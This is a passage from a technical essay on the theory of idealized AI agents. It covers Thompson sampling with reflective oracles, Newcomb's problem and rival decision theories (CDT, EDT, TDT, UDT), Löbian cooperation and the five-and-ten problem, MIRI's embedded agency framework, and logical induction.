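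Leike and colleagues avoid this outcome with Thompson sampling, a method from the 1930s. The agent draws a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts as if it were true. After a while it updates its beliefs and draws again. Agent 2 would ignore hell in about one draw in ten, so the chance that it never does so in 44 draws is below 1 per cent. When it departs from its policy and still receives a reward, it can rule hell out.

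Leike and colleagues proved that if all the agents use Thompson sampling over the reflective class, then for any margin $\varepsilon$, the probability that an agent's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of a best response tends to 1. This holds in any computable environment with any finite number of agents, and limit-computable policies achieve it. The result applies only to situations the agents reach. Because they cannot learn about parts of the game they never enter, they may have false beliefs about what would have happened there.

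The theorem has a drawback for an agent that can be destroyed, because it compares the agent's policy with the best one available from its present position, after any damage has been done. If hell is real and a Thompson sampler walks into it, every policy earns zero from then on, so the agent's policy counts as optimal. The same would apply to a robot that tried the anvil and received only blank percepts afterwards. Thompson sampling reaches equilibrium by taking the risks that the Bayesian agents refuse, so it offers no protection against a fatal mistake.

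### The repaired proof of 2025

Hutter joined the work in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), written with Wyeth, Leike (by then at Anthropic) and Taylor (by then at the Median Group). They wrote that the 2016 paper had concentrated on unknown games and had not fully formulated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game.

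The missing part was a policy that could represent a player's ignorance of its opponent. This policy must belong to the reflective class and, for each policy in the class, give any course of play at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the other policy gives it. An ordinary weighted average is not enough, because Solomonoff's weights add up to less than 1. Wyeth and colleagues built the policy from a program that consults the oracle about its own code. To calculate the probability of the next action, the program divides by the probability that its own completed version gave to the history so far, which it gets from the oracle.

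Players who hold this belief about one another and maximise expected reward meet Kalai and Lehrer's condition. In a known repeated game, they eventually play much as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, players who care mostly about the next round come to choose heads about half the time. This is surprising, because a player who maximises expected reward never needs to randomise. These players randomise when both actions have equal value and the oracle breaks the tie.

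The earlier impossibility proofs are still valid, but the reflective class does not satisfy their assumptions. The economist John Nachbar had shown that no class can satisfy a certain set of conditions simultaneously. One condition is that for every random policy in the class, there is a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the random policy gives more than some minimum probability. Wyeth and colleagues describe a policy that violates this condition. In round $t$, it queries the oracle about the $t$-th program on a list of all programs and does the opposite. Any deterministic policy appears somewhere on the list, so in some round it takes an action that Wyeth and colleagues' policy never takes.

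Another impossibility proof adds a small random amount to each payoff, so that two actions almost never have equal value. Rational players then stop randomising, and they either fail to predict each other or miss a chance to exploit what they predict. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable and does not include arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs. They also argue that the oracle determines how to complete programs that don't halt, which influences the players' beliefs enough to make the two actions equal in value.

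In unknown games, the players don't have to know at first that other players exist. Each starts with hypotheses about its whole environment, treating any other players as part of it, and Thompson sampling again leads them towards equilibrium.

All of these theorems require every player to use the same reflective oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues admit that it is hard to see how to justify this. In a simple coordination game, two drivers meet on a narrow road and are safe if both keep left or both keep right. Both arrangements are Nash equilibria, so one reflective oracle leads both drivers to keep left and another leads both to keep right. If the drivers consult different oracles, they may collide, even though both reason perfectly. A shared oracle therefore solves part of the coordination problem in advance. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that assuming a shared oracle may be reasonable for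 members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind.

It is easier to defend for an agent that predicts itself, since only one agent is involved. Self-AIXI is uncertain of its own policy, and Wyeth and colleagues used the oracle to give it consistent beliefs about what it will do. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, went further and built agents whose hypotheses describe the agent and its surroundings together. That paper, which Hutter also co-authored, calls reflective oracles a "landmark mathematical construction". Its agents treat their own choices as evidence about similar agents, so they can cooperate with a copy of themselves, unlike the agents of 2015.

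### The parts of the boundary that remain

In their paper on embeddedness failures, Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI an "excellent (and perhaps underappreciated)" approach to embeddedness. They value it mainly because the limit-computable oracle gives it an anytime algorithm, which can be stopped at any moment for a provisional answer and gives better answers in the long run. Universal-AI researchers had thus accepted a construction that AIXI's critics devised to fix it.

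Reflective oracles remove only one of the three components of the Cartesian boundary, AIXI's absence from its own hypothesis class. The agent's input and output channels remain fixed. The 2025 version labels every symbol as an action or a percept, and if a program prints the wrong kind, the oracle treats that program as if it had never halted. Like AIXI, the agent also plans as if it will always choose its own future actions, so the theory doesn't represent another program taking over the agent's hardware.

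The oracle also removes one way of representing death. Martin and colleagues interpreted the missing probability in AIXI's mixture as the chance that its percepts will end. A reflective oracle reassigns that probability to ordinary percepts, so another percept follows in every environment the agent considers. Designers who want the agent to avoid the anvil would have to rely on an explicit death state.

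The most serious limitation, according to Wyeth and Hutter, is that reflective AIXI still has unbounded computation. This was partly deliberate, because Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano hoped that studying perfect reasoners inside their environments would show which difficulties come from being part of the world and which from limited computing power. In 2016 MIRI proposed logical induction as a different theory for agents with limited computation. But some of the critics' cases depend on the physical effects of computation. In Soares's HeatingUp game, the agent loses because its processor gets hot, but an imaginary oracle produces no heat, even when it answers hard questions.

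Wyeth and Hutter also say it is unclear how reflective AIXI would treat recursive self-improvement. A Gödel machine may rewrite its code to run faster, and a robot may buy a better processor. Reflective AIXI gets each answer from the oracle in a single step, so neither change would help it.

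## How Newcomb's problem joined the criticism of AIXI

The agents that Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano built from reflective oracles defect against exact copies of themselves because they judge each move only by what it causes. Philosophers have argued about that rule since 1969, when Robert Nozick published a puzzle called Newcomb's problem. In 2009 writers on LessWrong began to propose replacements for the rule, and by 2014 this work had become part of the case against AIXI.

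### Two boxes

An agent faces two boxes. A transparent one holds \$1,000, and an opaque one holds either \$1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A very reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
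| **Agent takes one box** | \$1,000,000 | \$0 |
| **Agent takes both** | \$1,001,000 | \$1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) treats the agent's action as evidence about things it cannot see, while causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the action causes. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write the value of an action $a$ under each theory as

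$$V_{\text{EDT}}(a)=\sum_s P(s\mid a)\sum_e P(e\mid s,a)\,u(e)$$

$$V_{\text{CDT}}(a)=\sum_s P(s)\sum_e P(e\mid s,a)\,u(e)$$

Here $s$ is a hidden state that the action does not affect (such as the contents of the opaque box), $e$ is the percept that follows, and $u(e)$ is its utility. The formulas differ only in the probability they use for $s$.

Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, and the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty. Under EDT, taking one box is worth \$990,000 and taking both is worth \$11,000. Under CDT, taking one box is worth \$500,000 and taking both is worth \$501,000. CDT recommends taking both boxes however likely the opaque one is to be full, because its contents are already fixed and the other box adds \$1,000. EDT recommends taking one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. Philosophers have not settled which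 choice is right. In a 2009 survey with 931 responses, 31.4 per cent favoured taking both boxes and 21.3 per cent favoured taking one.

EDT does worse in another puzzle. A parasite makes people ill and also makes them fond of cats. An agent must decide whether to stroke a kitten. Stroking it is worth 1, having the parasite is worth −10, and half of all people have it. If 80 per cent of infected people stroke the kitten but only 20 per cent of healthy people do, EDT assigns −7 to stroking and −2 to refusing. An agent following EDT therefore refuses, and misses the pleasure without becoming any healthier. CDT assigns −4 to stroking and −5 to refusing, so an agent following CDT strokes the kitten.

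### One computation in several places

Yudkowsky had often mentioned an unpublished *timeless decision theory* (TDT). On 13 August 2009, Dai wrote that there was little hope of seeing it soon and posted an alternative, *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Six days later, Yudkowsky summarised TDT in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009).

TDT turns the Golden Law of 2003 into a procedure. If identical calculators on Mars and Venus compute the same sum, someone who doesn't know the answer can read it on one and infer what the other shows. An ordinary causal graph, a diagram of what causes what, can't represent this inference, because it treats the two displays as independent once the calculators' starting states are fully known. Yudkowsky therefore added a node for the result of the calculation, with both displays as its effects.

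A TDT agent adds such a node for its own decision. To evaluate an action, it sets the node to that action and works out how everything that depends on the node changes. In Newcomb's problem, both the prediction and the movement of the agent's hand depend on the node, so setting it to "one box" also fills the opaque box. The presence of the parasite does not depend on the node, so the agent strokes the kitten. Yudkowsky claimed that a correctly drawn graph would solve 95 per cent of the similar problems he had seen in the literature. He admitted that he had no complete method for drawing one, especially when one computation reasons about another without running it.

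A commenter found a case where TDT does worse than CDT. A designer submits a program to play a Prisoner's Dilemma against TDT programs, which have its code but cannot tell whether they are playing it or each other. Both players get 5 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0. If the submitted program always defects and a TDT program is equally likely to face it or another TDT program, the TDT program's expected score is 2.5 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it cooperates. A submitted CDT program therefore scores 6, while a submitted TDT program scores only 5. Yudkowsky replied that he had designed TDT for cases where the other party responds only to the agent's decision. In this game, the opponents respond to how the submitted program makes its decision.

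Dai's proposal became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). His agent has source code $S$, receives an input $X$ containing all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output $Y$. Dai treated the physical universe as a program that calls $S$ as a subroutine, perhaps in several places. Choosing $Y$ determines the result of every call with the input $X$, including calls to any other subroutine logically equivalent to $S$. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor calls $S$ to decide whether to fill the box, the world later calls $S$ to determine what the agent takes, and both calls return the same answer.

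One of Dai's examples is *counterfactual mugging*. The agent has \$100, and Omega, a reliable predictor, tosses a coin. On heads, Omega asks for the \$100. On tails, it pays \$10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that pays ends up with \$5,050 on average, compared with \$100 for one that refuses. But once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses money. AIXI drops every program that predicted tails, so it has no reason to pay. Dai's agent still considers what each output would do in both worlds, so it pays.

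In February 2010, Dai revised the theory so that the agent chooses a whole mapping from inputs to outputs, which lets copies with different inputs coordinate. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a mapping $f$ as

$$EU(f)=\sum_E M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

where $M(f,E)$ is the probability that the agent's mathematical judgement gives to the history $E$ if the agent implements $f$. The agent finds the best mapping before it looks at any input. Most of the difficulty is hidden in $M$. Dai simply assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies these probabilities, and he named its workings as an open problem. The other open problem was how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

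### Cooperation by proof

Proof-based agents replace the intuition with a search for proofs of statements such as "if my code outputs this, the world program outputs that". Such an agent needs no separate method for finding its copies, because a valid proof must account for every place where the agent's code affects the world program's output.

*Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) applied the idea to programs that can read each other's code. Its FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. But FairBot's code implies that if there is a proof that FairBot cooperates with FairBot, then it does cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so both programs find it and cooperate.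 Vladimir Slepnev first showed this in 2012.

Löb's theorem, which had stopped agents from trusting their successors, here lets two agents trust each other, even if their programs are in different languages. FairBot also never cooperates with a defector, as long as its proof system proves only true statements. But it does cooperate with a program that cooperates with everyone, when it could safely defect. LaVictoire and colleagues fixed this with PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

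### Five and ten

Löb's theorem can also lead a proof-based agent to an obviously bad choice. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, the survey they first posted in 2018, work through a case that Fallenstein had described in 2013. An agent can take a \$5 note or a \$10 note and cares only about money. The world is a program $U$ that outputs 10 if the agent's program $A$ outputs 10, and 5 if $A$ outputs 5. The agent knows both programs. It spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form

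$$(A=5\rightarrow U=x)\ \text{and}\ (A=10\rightarrow U=y)$$

where $x$ and $y$ can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds one in which $x$ is greater than $y$, it takes the \$5. If it finds none, it takes the \$10.

Let $P$ be the version with $x=5$ and $y=0$. It seems false, because taking the \$10 would give 10. But the agent can prove it:

1. Suppose there is a proof of $P$ that the agent has time to find. The agent then takes the \$5.
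2. $U$ outputs 5, so the first half of $P$ is true.
3. The agent does not take the \$10. In formal logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so the second half of $P$ is also true.
4. So if $P$ has a proof, $P$ is true. The agent's proof system can establish this too.
5. By Löb's theorem, $P$ has a proof.

If the search is long enough, the agent finds the proof and takes the \$5. $P$ is logically true, but it is wrong about what would have happened if the agent had taken the \$10. Experience doesn't correct the mistake, since the agent receives \$5, which is consistent with $P$. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of $P$ a spurious proof.

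Changing the agent's design may not solve the problem. The original design takes the \$5 if it finds a proof and the \$10 by default. An agent that instead acts on the shortest proof comparing the two actions will take the \$10, because the sensible proof is very short. But if $U$ is replaced with an equivalent program that is harder to analyse, the spurious proof may be shorter than the sensible one.

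### Why AIXI takes the ten

AIXI avoids this problem because its formula treats the actions as free variables. The maximisation tries each action, and every environment program has to return a percept for each one. Given 5 as input, $U$ returns 5, and given 10 it returns 10, so AIXI takes the \$10. Because of the Cartesian boundary, none of AIXI's hypotheses contains its own code, so it cannot prove that it will not take the \$10, or even assign a probability to taking it.

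AIXI's behaviour in Newcomb's problem depends on the weights of its programs. Some programs fix the contents of the opaque box in advance. Others, like the echo hypotheses in the game against a copy, fill the box according to the action they receive. If the second kind has weight $w$, taking one box instead of both gains \$999,000 with weight $w$ and loses \$1,000 with weight $1-w$, so AIXI takes one box if $w$ is above 0.001. This threshold is low, so AIXI may well get the million, although its choice would rest on the false hypothesis that its action fills the box.

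Everitt and colleagues describe the difficulty more generally. The usual formula for an agent outside its world requires a probability for each percept given each action, but it does not specify which probability to use when the evidential and causal theories disagree, as they do in Newcomb's problem. The question rarely arises for an agent outside its world, because nothing in that world depends on how the agent decides.

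### The argument under Bensinger's post

In March 2014, the two lines of work met in the comments on Bensinger's *Solomonoff Cartesianism*. A defender of UDT, who had attended two MIRI workshops on decision theory, suggested that somebody had already solved the problem Bensinger was describing. The commenter argued that logical facts have physical consequences. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem implies that no computer will ever find a counterexample to it. A decision is also a logical fact about what an algorithm outputs, so an agent can deduce its physical consequences without a special bridge hypothesis for its own experience.

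Another reader applied UDT to the anvil problem. A UDT agent would see in its model that dropping the anvil destroys things that depend on its future outputs, and would reject the plan unless it had strange preferences. Its preferences would also be about the world itself, so it would have no reward channel to seize.

According to the reply to the defender, UDT might explain one part of how bridge hypotheses work, but it does not solve naturalized induction. UDT does not specify which universes an agent should consider or how much weight each deserves. It also leaves open how to recognise a process that runs the agent's computation, how to reason with a model smaller than the world, and how an agent made of parts should modify itself. A UDT agent chooses a mapping from a fixed set of sensory inputs to actions, so it is unclear what happens when the agent adds a sensor.

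The defender proposed a pre-processor to convert all sensory data into a standard format, and expected several of the other problems to disappear once someone had a good theory of logical uncertainty. Such a theory would have made this a useful reduction, but none existed in 2014. Bensinger asked for concrete cases in which a UDT agent does better than AIXI, since they would show that AIXI has a fault that can be formally repaired.

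### Blackmail and the search for a better rule

MIRI made the connection part of its technical programme with a 2014 report, which it later extended. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) start from the same difficulty as the five-and-ten problem, although they do not mention AIXI. The difficulty is that a deterministic agent takes only one action, so to compare that action with the alternatives it has to consider a world in which part of the machinery does something it does not actually do.

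Their argument against EDT uses a form of blackmail. A share-trading agent assigns a 0.4 per cent probability to a scandal that would cost it \$150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the agent perfectly finds out whether the scandal is real. The researcher asks for \$100 million only if either there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. An EDT agent that receives the request pays, since paying is evidence that there is no scandal. It receives the request 99.6 per cent of the time, so its expected loss is \$100.2 million. An agent that always refuses has an expected loss of \$0.6 million.

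CDT is open to a different threat. The researcher can release a virus that will cost both parties at least \$150 million unless the agent pays \$100 million, and will release it only if sure of being paid. Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays because paying is cheaper. The researcher can predict this and therefore releases the virus.

A CDT agent that expected this before the researcher copied its code would rewrite itself to refuse. But if the researcher already has a copy of the original code, the agent assumes that rewriting itself won't affect what the copy does, so it sees no benefit in changing. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that designers cannot rely on an agent to repair its own decision theory. They also doubted that CDT's causal graph could represent an agent whose transistors overheat or whose program runs across several machines.

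They found two promising ideas in UDT: choosing a policy before observing anything, and treating the choice as the output of an algorithm. Their proof-based version goes through the outcomes from best to worst and returns the first policy it can prove leads to one of them. In the virus case, the researcher predicts the agent's choice by running the same algorithm. The agent can therefore prove that refusing means no blackmail, so it refuses and loses nothing.

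This design also avoids the five-and-ten trap. The agent first looks for a policy that provably yields 10. A proof that taking the \$5 yields 10 would make the agent take the \$5 and receive only 5, so a system that proves only truths contains no such proof. The agent finds the correct proof for the \$10.

But the procedure needs an oracle that can tell whether a proof exists, and it works poorly when outcomes are random or when other agents search for proofs about it. It can also give wrong recommendations for other programs. If a program always outputs "low", any statement follows from the false premise that it outputs "medium", so the procedure may recommend "medium" even when "high" is better.

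Better prediction can even be a disadvantage. In a game described by Slepnev, two players each write down a number from 0 to 10 and receive that many dollars if the numbers add up to 10 or less. If a human plays against a UDT agent and knows that it can predict her choice, she writes 9 and the agent writes 1. Soares and Fallenstein found this result uncomfortable and said that there was no satisfactory theory of logical counterfactuals. Such a theory would define what would follow if an algorithm gave a different output from the one it actually gives.

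### Decisions in sequence

Everitt and colleagues, who worked on universal AI, began their 2015 paper at a Canberra workshop sponsored by MIRI. Earlier work on causal and evidential decision theory had concentrated on single choices, while an agent like AIXI makes many in a row. In the paper, each agent's model of the world includes beliefs about its own future actions. The model has to give every action a nonzero probability, because conditioning on an action with probability zero would mean dividing by zero.

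CDT has one natural extension to a series of choices, but EDT has two, because an evidential agent can treat either its next action or its whole future policy as evidence. Everitt and colleagues show how both evidential agents differ from the causal agent by adding a contract to Newcomb's problem. Before the prediction, the agent can pay \$300,000 to sign a contract that fines it \$2,000 if it takes both boxes. With a 99 per cent reliable predictor, the causal agent expects \$501,000 without the contract and \$700,000 with it, so it signs and then takes one box. Both evidential agents refuse to sign, since they will take one box anyway and expect \$990,000 without the contract.

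The two evidential agents disagree in a longer version of the kitten problem, where a doctor can remove the parasite but the visit lowers the agent's utility by 4. Healthy agents that don't see the doctor always meet a kitten, but infected ones meet it only a fifth of the time. The agent that uses its next action as evidence values staying at home at about −4.3, so it sees the doctor. The agent that uses its whole policy also counts its future refusal to stroke the kitten as evidence of health. It values staying at home at about −3.5, so it stays there.

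The second figure depends on a technicality in the model. Even an infected agent that meets no kitten has to take a second, meaningless action, with a probability of 1/2 for each option. Conditioning on that action halves the weight of this case. Without this halving, staying at home would be worth about −5.1 and both agents would see the doctor. The two theories still differ, but the example is weak evidence about which problems reveal the difference.

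Everitt and colleagues judged the theories by how much utility they produce, as Yudkowsky had. By this standard CDT fails in Newcomb's problem and EDT fails in the kitten example, so they accepted neither. They also conceded that none of their agents models an environment that contains the agent itself, and that their causal graphs leave out the logical link between an agent and its copy. They called a decision theory for physical agents an important open problem, so Hutter and two collaborators now shared the critics' view of what was missing.

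### Actions not taken and facts not observed

In 2018, Demski and Garrabrant presented decision theory as one of the four subproblems of embedded agency. AIXI chooses the action that maximises a function from actions to rewards, but an agent inside its world is not given such a function. It has to construct one by asking what would happen if it acted differently.

The difficulty remains when the agent reasons with probabilities. An agent certain that it will take the \$10 has to divide by zero to find the expected value of taking the \$5. If it is somewhat uncertain about its hardware, it avoids dividing by zero but may get a foolish answer. Suppose an agent almost always turns left, and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It may then judge turning right by what happens to agents with damaged circuits, and keep turning left for that reason alone.

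An agent could learn the real consequences by occasionally trying each action at random, at moments it cannot predict. This should work for the choice between the two notes if the agent faces it often enough. Demski and Garrabrant's counterexample is a security guard whose interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer may overlook a rare, random theft but would never hire a guard that steals as a matter of policy. The guard would wrongly learn from its experiments that stealing is a good option.

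People take the \$10 without trouble. Demski and Garrabrant suspect that the answer looks easy from outside because anyone who describes a decision problem has already divided the world into an agent and everything else. They think the problem remains because people inside the world still make such choices, and nobody can yet describe formally how.

They also discuss observations that the agent might have made but did not. Alice draws a high or low card and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability $p$ that it is high. Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. If her card is low, showing it costs her nothing. But if she always shows a low card, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses \$1 whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says 1/2 each time and she loses 25 cents. UDT recommends never showing the card, even when Alice is holding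 a low one.

This advice assumes that the earlier self who chose the policy could foresee every situation. AIXI's mixture covers every computable environment from the start, but an agent smaller than its world will have to think of new possibilities later, which its earlier self could not have planned for.

Yudkowsky and Soares have since developed these ideas into functional decision theory, which also treats a decision as the output of a computation. *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), a critical reply, defends taking both boxes even when the agent can see the million. It accepts that those who take one box usually end up richer but denies that this makes their choice rational. The objection is weaker for someone designing an agent. Soares and Fallenstein point out that CDT itself recommends building agents that refuse blackmail, as long as the blackmailer has not yet seen their code.

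Recent embedded agents from universal-AI researchers treat their own actions as evidence, which puts them closer to evidential decision theory (EDT). Soares and Fallenstein asked for a definition of a logical counterfactual, and finding one is still an open problem.

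## Embedded Agency, 2018: the four complications and embedded world-models

By 2018 the critics had written about copies, anvils, self-modifying programs, bridge hypotheses and logical counterfactuals, mostly in separate posts and reports. In *Embedded Agents*, MIRI researchers Demski and Garrabrant argued that these were all parts of one problem, which they called embedded agency. The post appeared on 29 October 2018 as the first in an illustrated series. They turned the series into a single paper in February 2019 and revised it in October 2020.

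### Alexei and Emmy

The series contrasts two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game, which he sees only on the screen and affects only through the controller. He is clever enough to hold the entire game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing. He may not know which game it is, but he knows what each possible game would do if he pressed a given button. He never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can change him. AIXI's formula is a good theory of how agents like Alexei work.

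Emmy lives in the world she is trying to affect. Her choice of action is part of that world, and her mind is far too small to hold an accurate, detailed model of it. She can improve herself, but she may damage her goals in the process. Demski and Garrabrant list four complications that distinguish her situation from Alexei's, and use them to divide the subject into four subproblems.

| Complication for Emmy | What Alexei can do instead | Subproblem |
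|---|---|---|
| She has no well-defined input and output channels | Treat the world as a function from his actions to their results | Decision theory |
| She is smaller than the world | Hold every possible world in his mind | Embedded world-models |
| She can reason about herself and improve herself | Assume he will never change | Robust delegation |
| She is made of the same kind of parts as the world | Treat himself as a single indivisible thing | Subsystem alignment |

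Robust delegation means making sure that a more capable successor, such as the agent's future self, still serves the original goals. Subsystem alignment means keeping an agent's parts from working against the whole.

"Embedded Agency" warns against treating the complications as a partition, because each one leads to others. For example, Emmy can improve herself because she is made of parts. A world much larger than she is may also contain copies of her, and then it is unclear which actions count as her output.

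Most of this list restates older objections to AIXI. The fourth complication is an addition, because earlier objections covered threats from outside the agent or from its own rewrites, while Emmy also has to worry about processes that start inside her as she thinks. The second complication is broader than the objection that AIXI is missing from its own hypothesis class. Reflective oracles fix that problem by giving the agent unlimited computation, which Emmy does not have.

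### A foil and an inspiration

Bensinger had called Solomonoff induction the wrong ideal for a physical reasoner. Demski and Garrabrant are friendlier to AIXI. They admit to using it as "a bit of a foil", but they also call it an inspiration, because it makes them feel that they really understand how Alexei works, and they want to understand Emmy equally well.

"Embedded Agency" objects that AIXI's unlimited size makes it too unlike the agents the paper tries to explain. Like the earlier critics, it does not fault AIXI for being impossible to run. AIXI can help explain the part of a real agent that roughly updates on evidence over a good enough set of hypotheses, but an embedded agent also has to solve other kinds of problems.

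The stated reason for the research changed too. MIRI's earlier agenda, by Soares and Fallenstein, listed things that would be valuable to know when aligning AI with human interests. Demski and Garrabrant describe their list as largely a reorganisation of that one, but they present it as a puzzle about how agency works. They worry that developers will build powerful systems using confused basic concepts, and they doubt that ordinary progress in AI will clear up the confusion. They do not expect a real AI to cause harm because it is "bad at counterfactuals".

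This answers people who could not see how a puzzle about \$5 and \$10 notes might lead to an accident. It also makes the program harder to evaluate, because the success or failure of a particular AI system would be weak evidence of whether the puzzles mattered.

### When every hypothesis is false

MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, the third part of the series, is about how an agent can model a world much larger than itself. An agent of limited size will usually have no hypothesis that describes the world exactly, so realizability fails.

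A small example shows what can then go wrong. Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 75 per cent of the time or 25 per cent of the time. The agent starts with equal weight on each. Every head multiplies the odds in favour of the 75 per cent hypothesis by 3, and every tail divides them by 3. If heads are ahead by $d$, the odds are

$$3^{d} : 1$$

After 100 tosses of a fair coin, one side is typically about 8 ahead. The odds are then 6,561 to 1 in favour of one false hypothesis, so the agent is almost certain of it. More tosses don't help, because the lead keeps returning to zero and eventually exceeds any given size in both directions. The agent therefore swings forever between near-certainty in one false hypothesis and in the other. Whenever it is confident, it gives one side a probability of about 75 per cent, although that side comes up only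 half the time.

The agent still has Solomonoff induction's guarantee that its total logarithmic loss is never more than 1 bit above that of the better of its two hypotheses. But both hypotheses predict badly, and in the long run the agent loses about 0.2 bits more per toss than someone who always says 50 per cent.

The guarantee is even less useful for decisions. Suppose that before each toss the agent can buy a 70-cent ticket that pays \$1 on heads or one that pays \$1 on tails. When it is confident in heads, it values the heads ticket at 75 cents and buys it, and it does the same with the tails ticket when it is confident in tails. It loses an average of 20 cents per ticket.

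Demski and Garrabrant write that without realizability, an agent's beliefs may oscillate or be poorly calibrated, and the agent may estimate averages or hidden quantities badly or misidentify what causes what. They point out that AIXI's predictions in an uncomputable world would still do nearly as well as those of any computable predictor, so AIXI need not assume that the world is computable. Whether it would also act well is unknown, because the existing proofs about its actions all assume realizability.

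### Maps that change the road

A larger memory would not always give the agent a true hypothesis. Suppose a mapmaker has to map an unfinished road, and the builders will look at the map and then choose a different route. Every map they see will be wrong, however good the mapmaker is. This resembles the liar paradox, the sentence "This sentence is not true", which is false if it is true and true if it is false.

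Players who can predict each other face the same difficulty in Matching Pennies, and reflective oracles resolve it by randomising. But agents with reflective oracles are assumed to know everything that follows from their beliefs. This property is called logical omniscience, and no agent of limited size has it.

### Uncertainty about mathematics

An agent might know the exact laws and starting state of its universe and still be unable to work out what happens next. Soares had called for a theory of this logical uncertainty, which ordinary probability theory does not account for.

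*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes logical uncertainty from uncertainty about the physical world. Finding out how a coin landed requires looking at it, but finding out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even only requires more calculation.

The laws of probability require that if $A$ implies $B$, then $B$ is at least as probable as $A$. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is in fact a 7. In formal logic, every statement then implies that the digit is a 7, including $1+1=2$. Before doing any calculation, a perfect Bayesian must therefore be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that $1+1=2$.

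Demski and Garrabrant explain why it works badly to let the agent start with inconsistent probabilities and correct them as it proves more theorems. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no computable assignment of probabilities is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory. A computable agent therefore starts with no correct hypothesis about mathematics, and its beliefs may swing wildly as it proves theorems, like those of the agent with the coin.

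The usual argument for obeying the laws of probability is that an agent that breaks them can be led to accept a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that together are sure to lose. But avoiding every Dutch book requires knowing every logical consequence of one's beliefs. A bookmaker who has proved one more theorem than the agent can always use that theorem to profit at the agent's expense. A realistic standard has to allow for losses to bookmakers who have done far more reasoning than the agent.

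### A market in mathematical statements

Logical induction sets such a standard. Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI published it in September 2016, two years before the embedded agency series. They treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth \$1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 30 per cent means anyone can buy or sell the share for 30 cents. The reasoner announces new prices every day.

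Meanwhile, a slow process adds theorems to a list. On day $n$, for example, the list might contain everything that the axioms of arithmetic can prove in at most $n$ characters. The reasoner is supposed to raise the price of a provable sentence well before its proof appears.

A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares. Each day it sees all the prices so far, including that day's, and places its orders. It has to be *efficiently computable*, meaning that its running time on day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. To decide whether a trader beats the market, Garrabrant and colleagues consider the set of values

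$$\Big\{\,W\Big(\sum_{i\le n}T_i\Big)\;:\; n\ge 1,\; W \text{ is still possible on day } n\Big\}$$

Here $T_i$ is the trade on day $i$, and $W$ is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence, chosen from those that the theorems published so far have not ruled out by simple logic. The expression $W(\sum T_i)$ is the total value of the trades so far if $W$ is correct. The trader *exploits* the market if this set has a lower bound but no upper bound, which means that its possible losses are limited while its possible winnings are not. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A reasoner whose prices meet this criterion is called a logical inductor.

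The criterion rules out beliefs that swing forever. Suppose the price of some sentence keeps falling below 40 cents and then rising above 60. A trader can buy one share each time the price is low and sell it when the price is high. It gains at least 20 cents per swing and never owns more than one share, so its profit grows without limit while its risk stays bounded. The criterion forbids prices that can be exploited this way, so a logical inductor's price for every sentence must converge.

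A trader that buys 10 shares on the first swing, 100 on the next and 1,000 on the one after may profit every time, but it does not count as exploiting the market because the amount it could lose grows without limit.

Other good properties follow in similar ways. Suppose no efficient program can predict the distant digits of π better than by giving each a one in ten chance of being a 7. If the reasoner kept selling shares in "the $n$th digit is a 7" for 7 cents, a trader could buy them steadily and gain about 3 cents on each, on average. So the price has to approach 10 cents.

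Self-referential sentences require one more rule. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader could buy whenever the price is below 50 cents and sell otherwise, so the reasoner could not find a price at which the trader would stop trading. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with the price. A trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must then do neither at some price in between. Reflective oracles remove a similar jump by answering at random.

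### What logical induction supplies

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists. Their algorithm gives limited budgets to a growing collection of traders, and each day it finds prices at which the traders' combined trades can make almost no profit. They also proved that logical inductors learn what they currently believe and come to trust their future beliefs more than their present ones. In the limit, a logical inductor's beliefs do at least as well as Solomonoff's mixture, up to a constant factor in the probabilities.

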